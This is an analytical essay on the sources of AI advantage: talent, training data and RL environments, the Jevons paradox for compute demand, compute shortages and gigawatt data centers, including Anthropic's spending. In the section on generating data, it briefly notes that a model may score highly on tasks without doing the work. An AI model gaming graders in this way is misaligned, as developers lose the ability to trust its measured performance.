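Talent may not be a separate source of power if researchers move to where the compute is. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. The vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay, according to Epoch AI. A country that can't get chips may therefore also lose some of its best researchers.

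It is plausible that compute attracts skilled researchers, but its effect is hard to separate from that of money. Meta's experience suggests that compute isn't enough by itself. In 2025 the company already had plenty of chips, but it still needed to offer extraordinary pay to attract the best researchers.

Skilled researchers can also make up for a lack of compute indirectly, because good models bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for chips. 凤凰网 reports, citing SpaceX's filings, that the Colossus 2 data center supplies Anthropic with computing under agreements that cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX is training Grok 5 at the same site, so it is renting chips to a competitor whose models are better than its own. Export controls make it much harder for a Chinese developer to get chips this way, however much money it raises.

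Another objection is that skilled staff don't give a company a lasting advantage, because people take what they know to their next employer. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, for example. Wu and colleagues note that about 85% of job advertisements from the leading American labs are for San Francisco, so many researchers can change employers without moving house. That should spread tacit knowledge quickly. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped between laser laboratories involved someone working temporarily at another laboratory.

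A skilled AI team can apparently rebuild much of what it can't learn in person, provided it has enough chips for the experiments. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released R1 only four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, even though know-how should spread more slowly from San Francisco if few researchers return to China. The Soviets needed four years to copy an atomic bomb from a detailed description. AI researchers can run many experiments in the time it takes to build one factory, and they publish a lot.

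If know-how spreads this fast, a company that pays $100 million for a researcher may be buying a lead of only a few months. That lead is worth the price only to a company with a very large cluster to use it on.

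## Is data now scarcer than compute?

Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them but leave the training data behind. A developer with data that rivals can't get might therefore stay ahead for longer than the few months that an advantage in know-how seems to last. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argued in 2018 that a developer with enough chips and good enough engineers gains most from more data.

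### What developers train on

Developers pretrain models on web text, which anyone can collect. They can also use archives, such as a newspaper's back issues, but the owner can charge for them or refuse. Developers also pay experts to write example answers and grade AI-generated ones. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to do this work.

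Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe the environment for these tasks as a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task tells the model what to do there, such as make a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a correct one. Training then reinforces what the model did in its successful attempts. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000, and most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each.

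Finally, companies have records of how customers use their products, such as whether a programmer kept or deleted the code that a model wrote.

| Kind of data | Who can get it | Can models generate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Almost anyone | Partly, by rewriting or imitating it |
| Licensed archives | Whoever the owner will sell to | No |
| Expert-written examples | Anyone who can pay | Partly, if someone can check the answers |
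| Tasks with automatic scoring | Anyone who can pay, unless the sale is exclusive | Partly, most easily in mathematics and code |
| Records of use | The company that runs the product, and its buyers | Only as simulations |

Most of this is for sale, often to several competitors at once. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which suggests that sellers expect to sell non-exclusive work several times.

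Chinese developers buy from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. SemiAnalysis believes that one of those firms, Surge AI, sold Moonshot and Z.ai environments that played a major role in improving the two labs' models. Mercor, another American supplier, plans to open an Asian office and wants more Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

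*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government could use existing law to stop such sales. That would make data a second point of control alongside chips, but a much less secure one, because a buyer can copy a dataset but not a chip. Mercor lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach, according to the Chinese technology press article *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026).

### The forecast that text would run out

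Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the world's public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained each model on an unusually large amount of text for its size. Their first forecast, in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

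DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the 300 trillion tokens of public text. If it trained bigger models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters used per token, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 106 trillion tokens. A run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 83 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute, would take all 300 trillion. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the text would be enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. A shortage of public text is therefore mainly a problem for companies with enormous amounts of compute, and a follower will run out of chips before it runs out of text.

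Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese data business, is gloomier, reporting that developers have already used nearly all the good text online. Both accounts could be right if developers have become stricter about what counts as good. Either way, models kept improving, partly because labs put more effort into the later stages of training, which use data that people or models produce specifically for training. Villalobos and colleagues had suggested synthetic data as one way to continue progress.

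### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much, and probably most, of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency count better data and better algorithms together, and Millidge would measure them separately.

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Millidge says the two have very similar designs, but Qwen3 is far better because Alibaba trained it on more data and on vast numbers of synthetic questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Microsoft's small Phi models, which learn largely from curated and synthetic text, also improved a lot without a matching increase in size or compute. Millidge also cites Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labeled data and each had revenue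 of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs.

The revenue shows that labs value data, but not how much of their progress comes from it. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is more convincing, though Alibaba also used far more compute per parameter.

In the February essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely agrees with Millidge and thinks synthetic data is the strongest part of the argument. But Ho points out that developers often generate synthetic data with a larger model, while estimates of training compute include only the smaller model that learns from it. The benefit of the larger model's compute then looks like an efficiency gain, so some of the progress that Millidge credits to data comes from uncounted compute.

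Ho doubts that data explains enough, partly because studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs still find very fast progress. When Ho and colleagues tried to separate the sources of the gains, most seemed to come from models learning more from each token, which fits Millidge's view. Ho gives this result little weight because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it.

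Gundlach's figures from the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that data matters less, since better data accounts for only about 40% of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, by a rough estimate. But the speedrun leaves out post-training, where good data probably matters most.

Millidge proposed an experiment that would settle much of this. Researchers would train an old design and a new one on old data and, separately, on new data, using the same compute each time. Suppose new data alone made training 20 times as efficient, a new design alone made it 4 times as efficient, and both together made it 80 times as efficient. Data would then account for 68% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If both together made training 200 times as efficient instead, part of the gain would come from combining them, and nobody could sensibly assign that part to either one.

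### What laboratories spend on data

Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't list data separately, so outsiders have to estimate what these companies spend on it from leaks and suppliers' accounts.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a far lower figure, tens of millions of dollars a year, which it expected to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion is only about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly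 $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Mercor's sales offer another check on how spending on data compares with spending on compute. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even if Anthropic had paid all $559 million, that would be only 6% of what it spent on compute. Total data spending is higher, because Mercor has several large competitors and labs also make data themselves, but it would have to be many times higher to rival compute spending.

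Mercor's first-half revenue grew 70% in a year, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense grew 3.8-fold. Mercor's growth sped up during those six months, and 茄子 reports that its annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June. According to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, contractors receive 60% to 70% of that revenue. The full amount is still the right one for comparing what labs pay for data with what they pay for chips.

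These figures don't prove that data is plentiful, because an input can be cheap and still limit production. Several people told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck is making more tasks without losing quality, and one founder said it was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. Managers have to motivate contractors, check their work and make sure they aren't asking a chatbot for the answers. Quality suffers when this doesn't happen, as in a 5 million yuan order in China that Z Finance describes. The order passed through layers of subcontractors until the workers earned 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, and the work was careful in the first 5% and padded in the rest.

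But if good tasks were much scarcer than chips, labs should be bidding up the price of tasks until data took a large share of their budgets. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost. The $400 an hour paid to lawyers may be a sign that prices are rising, but labs still spend most of their billions on compute.

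### Making data by running models

A lab with plenty of compute can also produce some of its own data. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate 16 attempts at each problem and keeps one. If the model uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, each token kept takes 2 × 37 billion × 16, or about 1.2 trillion operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on that token takes 6 × 32 billion, or about 0.2 trillion. Making the data in this example takes about six times as much compute as one pass of training on it.

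In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are the training data. Human-made tasks are only the starting point, and their usefulness depends on how much compute the developer has. The usual methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 73% chance. More compute can therefore make a task useful that was previously too hard. Labs can also save the successful attempts as training examples for other models.

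Labs with plenty of compute still need good tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning, but Barber and Denain warn that labs waste much of that compute if their tasks are poor or too similar. A lab may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so it needs a steady supply of harder ones. A stock of tasks loses value as models improve, which makes it a poor way to keep a lead.

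AI can write some of the new tasks, but a model may find a way to get a high score without doing the work. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone uses AI to build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Even people find graders hard to get right. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and that a check of 138 of the tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them.

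Judging data takes compute as well. Buyers in China now test a supplier's data by training a model with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help, Z Finance reports. A developer that can run more of these tests will waste less money on bad data. The suppliers need chips too. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

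So developers can produce data largely with compute when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Data depends less on compute in fields like law or medicine, where only an experienced person can judge the result. A small amount of human work can help a lot in those fields. Mercor says that training a Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists raised its success rate on a separate set of tasks from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, which many developers without a giant data center could afford. But Mercor was testing its own product, and the gain may not carry over to other kinds of work.

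### Data from a large user base

Usage data is the best candidate for data that rivals can't get. People who use an AI product reveal what they want from it and where it fails, and a better product attracts more users, who produce more data. Cursor builds training tasks from its users' data, and xAI's models improved greatly after xAI began working with Cursor.

Even these records are for sale. 硅星人 reports that records of users' behavior sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440) and complete records of someone's work on a task for around 10,000 yuan. When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend said it would be better to stop making products and sell data. A developer with few users can buy some of the data it lacks, but 10,000 behavior records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The biggest AI companies are also unlikely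 to sell theirs.

Having a huge number of users may also help less than it seems. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe rarely reports how dinner turned out, whereas a programmer's tests show whether the code works. Tucker and colleagues assume that extra data eventually helps less and less, so a model should learn much less from the billionth conversation than from one of the first million. Anthropic has far fewer users than OpenAI, but in August 2026 its two best models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's main index. Anthropic's customers do a lot of programming, so this is stronger evidence against the value of having many users than against the value of usage data.

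Tucker and colleagues also explain why a small advantage from data could still matter. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before an error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. If usage data supplies the remaining rare cases, a company with that data could sell a much more dependable product even though its model scores only slightly higher on a test.

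That advantage is likely to be strongest in particular industries. A company such as Salesforce knows its own software's quirks better than any AI lab does, and it can decide which labs to work with. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. An AI developer can't overcome such a refusal by buying more chips, but it can build an imitation of the site and train on that.

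## Does cheaper AI raise or lower the demand for compute?

Better methods, distillation and good data let developers reach a given capability with less compute. That would reduce demand for chips if people used a fixed amount of AI. But people use more AI when it gets cheaper, and they may use so much more that demand for chips rises.

### Jevons and coal

The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in 1865. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, recounts that more efficient steam engines needed less coal for the same work, yet demand for coal had grown. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that better engines made coal more attractive to buy and opened up new uses for it.

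When greater efficiency leads to extra use, economists call the extra use a rebound. Most rebounds are partial. Someone who buys a car that needs half as much fuel and then drives 20% further still burns 40% less. In the Jevons paradox, also called backfire, total use rises. For that to happen here, the driver would have to drive more than twice as far as before.

Suppose better algorithms let each chip do k times as much AI work, and competition makes the price of that work fall k-fold. Demand has an elasticity e, which means that a 1% lower price leads to about e% more use. Customers then buy k^e times as much AI. Each piece of work takes 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by

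k^e / k = k^(e−1)

Efficiency gains raise total compute use only if the price elasticity of demand for AI is above 1. With a tenfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 32 times as much AI, and total compute use rises about 3.2-fold. With an elasticity of 0.7, they buy five times as much AI, and total compute use falls by half.

This assumes that anyone can get more chips at the same price. If the stock of chips is fixed, a tenfold efficiency gain produces ten times as much AI work, and the price of that work falls until customers want all of it. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price falls 4.6-fold, so each chip earns 2.2 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.7, it falls 27-fold, and each chip earns about a third of what it did. An elasticity of 1 still separates the two cases, but the efficiency gain now changes the rent for chips instead of their number.

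Demand responds to efficiency gains very differently in different markets. Greater efficiency has often raised total water use, while better fuel economy in cars tends to just save money, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centers of all kinds grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%.

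### The argument after DeepSeek-R1

Shares in chip companies fell sharply in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, because many investors concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox.

Epoch AI soon reached a similar conclusion but thought the comparison with energy was misleading, because most studies of modern energy markets find only partial rebounds. It looked instead at spending on AI compute, which had risen more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era even as the compute needed for a given level of performance fell quickly.

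The essay gives two reasons why efficiency might raise spending on compute. Better algorithms improve the expected results of very large training runs, which makes those runs a better investment. DeepSeek's designs for V3 should have this effect, because they also help larger models. Cheaper AI can also replace other business expenses, above all labor. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could do every job, spending on compute might grow a hundredfold as a share of the economy.

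The thousandfold rise shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the rise, since models were also gaining new abilities and investors might have paid for bigger clusters anyway.

The essay's own history of computing is a reason not to assume that past growth in demand will continue. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, but that share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that most people had the machines they wanted and had little use for a second phone, for example. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for reasoning models won't level off in this way as long as more compute gives better answers. That seems too strong, since customers will stop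 paying once a slightly better answer is worth less to them than it costs.

### How customers respond to price

Most of the direct evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, but it comes from comparing different models, and the cheaper ones are usually worse.

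Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. Their estimated elasticity was 0.55 before they adjusted for differences between models, 1.08 after they did, and 1.11 when they also adjusted for lasting differences between sellers.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold in the short run, although an elasticity of 1.11 looks like a weak form of it. When one seller cuts its price, it mostly takes customers from others that run the same model, so total use may barely change and the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. Lisk (2026) finds that OpenRouter's customers switch much more readily among open-weight models, or among closed ones, than between the two groups. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects the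 nearest estimates from ordinary cloud computing, which are 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study.

OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 were something like an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, it discounted Luna and Terra, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, through OpenRouter, but not the top version, Sol. It also cut its ordinary prices on July 30. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use before and during the offer. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

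| Model | Price from July 30 | Tokens used | Customers' spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% of the original | 13.8× | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% of the original | 5.6× | 2.2× | 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1× | 1.1× | none |

Both elasticities are above 1, but they again include switching between models. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models.

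Usage after the offer makes the numbers even harder to interpret. When the offer ended, the price of both models doubled, because only OpenAI's ordinary price cuts remained. Yet over the next six days, customers used the models 38% more per day than during the offer. Customers may take a while to respond to a low price, or use may have been growing anyway, since OpenAI had launched the models only on July 9.

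The short-run elasticity of demand for AI as a whole is probably below 1. Nobody has a good estimate of the long-run elasticity, but it could be much higher because a company may need a year to build a product around a cheaper model.

### Growth from lower prices and from better models

People who believe in the paradox usually point to the growth in use. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, according to *Jevons or Bust*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A year later it processed 3.2 quadrillion a month. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses that figure to estimate the world total at 5 to 7 quadrillion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a total about twice as high and growth of around tenfold a year.

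Some of this growth would have happened even if prices hadn't fallen. Suppose a company didn't use AI for its bookkeeping last year because the models made too many mistakes. This year's model is good enough, so the company buys a million answers at last year's price. We can't tell from that increase whether it would buy two million answers at half the price.

We can't determine the elasticity of demand from growth in tokens, even if we attribute all of that growth to falling prices, because the result depends on which price we use. The price of a fixed level of ability falls about 13-fold a year, which would imply an elasticity of 0.9, while a market-wide index that falls 40% a year would imply 4.5.

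Researchers disagree about what happened to prices on OpenRouter in 2025. a16z reports that the price per token fell to about a third of its February level while use grew fivefold, though it admits the cause is hard to determine. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat that year, even though the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. If they are right, customers mostly used the savings to move to better models.

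Customers also use more tokens for each task. Borri and colleagues report that requests in which a model calls an outside tool, a common sign of an agent at work, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. The investment firm Apollo (2026) very roughly estimates that a reasoning model uses about 100 times as much compute as a model that answers directly, and a reasoning agent over 1,000 times as much.

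*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a model in which cheaper tokens lead developers to adopt more complex agents, and this raises the demand for compute more than ordinary market growth does. Lower prices explain part of the move to agents, since few people would let an agent work for an hour if tokens cost a hundred times more. But developers also had to wait for models that could finish a long task, however cheap tokens were.

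Token counts also overstate the growth in compute. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, and the provider can store and reuse its earlier work on that text. Borri and colleagues find that text handled this way grew to roughly 40–50% of all tokens.

If lower prices caused the growth, efficiency gains alone will keep pushing up the demand for chips. If better models caused it, demand could level off when models stop improving, and further efficiency gains would then free up chips.

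### The compute shortage

In April 2026, Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said that AI companies were running out of compute (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative*, 2026). Prices for AI chips were rising, and OpenAI had scaled back its video tool, Sora, to free compute for its main services. That summer, the heads of Alphabet and Amazon told investors that they couldn't meet demand, according to the investor Tunguz in *There’s not enough AI*. Companies that want investors to accept huge spending on data centers have a reason to claim a shortage, but scaling back a popular product hurts the company, so it is better evidence.

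In May, Epoch AI tried to measure the shortage by estimating how many tokens per second the world could produce if 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of all AI compute, ran only Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits this stage. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and their stored work on the prompt from memory, so memory speed is the main limit. Longer prompts slow both stages. Epoch AI estimated the time for each stage, then corrected its estimates with data from 111 test runs.

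It estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as engineers at Apple may or employees at Meta do. That gives 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to capacity was growing 2.9-fold a year. The last column uses these growth rates and the highest demand estimate.

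| Length of prompt | Capacity, output tokens per second | Time until demand exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 18 months |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | already exceeded, eightfold |

These dates are very uncertain. The calculation leaves out most of the world's AI chips, but it also assumes that none of the chips it does count are used for research or training. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing today's tokens are, and many of Google's tokens probably come from small models writing short search summaries. Engineers also keep finding ways to serve models with less compute. The case for a shortage is therefore much stronger for large models doing long tasks than for AI in general.

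Prices since then are consistent with this. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, as Tunguz notes. Google scheduled the prices of its two best Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, according to the programmer Willison. Prices for cheap models fell. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, to $1.20 per million output tokens, but left Sol's unchanged, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. OpenAI credited the cuts partly to Sol, which had found ways to run OpenAI's models more efficiently.

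Factors other than a shortage could also explain this. The top models may be bigger than their predecessors, or their owners may be taking larger profits, and competition from cheap Chinese models lowers prices mainly at the bottom of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) had already found in March that prices fell quickly for cheap models but did not fall steadily for flagships.

### Valuable compute and control over others

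If demand for compute keeps growing faster than supply, chip owners will get richer. The Jevons paradox can support that conclusion, but it doesn't show that compute is the source of AI power, as some people use it to argue. Chip owners can charge more when demand grows, but they have little control over customers who can easily switch to another supplier. The elasticity of demand doesn't measure how many suppliers those customers can choose from, since it could be 1.5 with five chip owners or with five thousand.

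The five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But they compete for customers, and high rents tempt owners to serve even their rivals. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents chips to both Google and Anthropic.

A compute shortage gives owners more control, because they have to choose whom to serve, and a customer they turn away can't easily go elsewhere. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Customers could also have fewer suppliers to choose from. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for everyone else to rent.

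Whether smaller users get priced out depends on what they want to do. In the earlier example, with a fixed stock of chips, a tenfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 1.5, a clinic pays 4.6 times less than before to have AI summarize its patients' records, even though chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller models, which should soon match today's best, while the largest models go to the users who can earn the most from them.

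A university that rents chips for its own experiments does worse, because its budget now buys less than half as many chip-hours. Each hour achieves ten times as much, so the university can still do more than before, but so can companies that can afford to keep all their chips. Owning the hardware doesn't protect against rising prices either. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, notes that the price of one common kind of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, which makes it more expensive to run even a free model at home.

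## What do gigawatt-scale data centers say about returns to scale?

A company that builds a data center is betting that people will still want its compute several years from now. AI companies and their suppliers made that bet on an enormous scale in 2026. Many people take this spending as evidence that more compute will keep producing better AI, and it deserves some weight because the companies have seen more of their own experiments than anyone outside. But a data center can pay for itself in several ways, some of which don't require bigger training runs to produce better models.

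### What a gigawatt site holds and costs

The largest AI data centers reached about a gigawatt in 2026, a little more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that in November the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, could supply its computers with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. About four-fifths of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Elsewhere, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, so the order is uncertain.

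Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's projection for July. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that the finished Abilene site will have over 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4. The site will cost $32 billion. Microsoft plans a bigger one in Wisconsin that should pass two gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because the chips are also improving.

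Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the buildings and equipment brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that this total would be about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. The owner therefore also risks higher annual costs if Nvidia's newer chips make the current ones obsolete early.

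Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Their total for the year is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) notes that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future sites, and to maintaining existing systems, rather than to buying chips.

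The AI labs mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year, so two more years of fourfold growth would bring it to about $640 billion, not far below what the four big companies are spending on everything in 2026. Epoch AI thinks keeping up such growth for more than a few years would take an economic transformation.

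Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, so we can compare its spending with its revenue. We calculated the first-quarter figures below by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
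| Third | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more, a reported $895.4 billion over about two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### Inferring a belief from spending

The argument from this spending is that the people who run these companies must expect more compute to remain worth buying. They know how their unreleased models respond to more compute, and they would be foolish to spend tens of billions of dollars on it otherwise.

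A company's spending is good evidence about returns to scale only under certain conditions. The company has to know something relevant that outsiders don't, and it has to lose its own money if it is wrong. It has to be free to spend less, since payments under a contract signed two years ago show only what it believed then. And the purchase has to be one that makes sense only if the company's belief is true. Compute largely fails this last condition, because the same chips can train models, test ideas and answer customers.

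Even if the argument works, rising spending doesn't mean that each extra chip improves a model as much as the last one did. Suppose a lab spends C on compute each year and earns

income = a × log2(C)

Every doubling of compute then adds the same amount, a, to the lab's income, so returns diminish steeply. An extra dollar of compute adds a / (C × ln 2), and the lab should stop buying when that falls to one dollar, which happens when C is about 1.44 × a. If a doubling is worth $12 billion, the best budget is about $17 billion. If customers come to value the same improvement four times as much, the best budget also quadruples, to about $69 billion, even though a doubling of compute improves the models no more than it did before.

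Something like this has probably happened. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A company whose customers are spending that much more has good reason to buy chips, whatever it thinks about scaling laws.

The table shows that Anthropic earned less per extra dollar of compute in the third quarter than in the second, but this doesn't necessarily mean that returns to scale fell. In the second quarter, it spent $2.3 billion more on compute and earned $6.8 billion more. In the third, it spent over $4 billion more than in the second and earned $5.4 billion more. But it also had to rent $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs significantly more, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, according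 to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Research compute also brings in no revenue until the resulting models go on sale.

### Customers, experiments and final training runs

Most of Anthropic's compute seems to go to making models, which suggests that the company doesn't buy it mainly to serve customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 27% of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and training, which puts inference at about 40% of the total. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same costs, but both are under half.

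Anthropic's plans fit this too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Companies can use more compute to develop models without making their final training runs bigger. If Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100 equivalents and each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could do 10^26 FLOP in under three days and about 3.4 × 10^27 in three months. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so it didn't need a gigawatt site for any of those runs. Several companies share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that a whole site is used for one training run.

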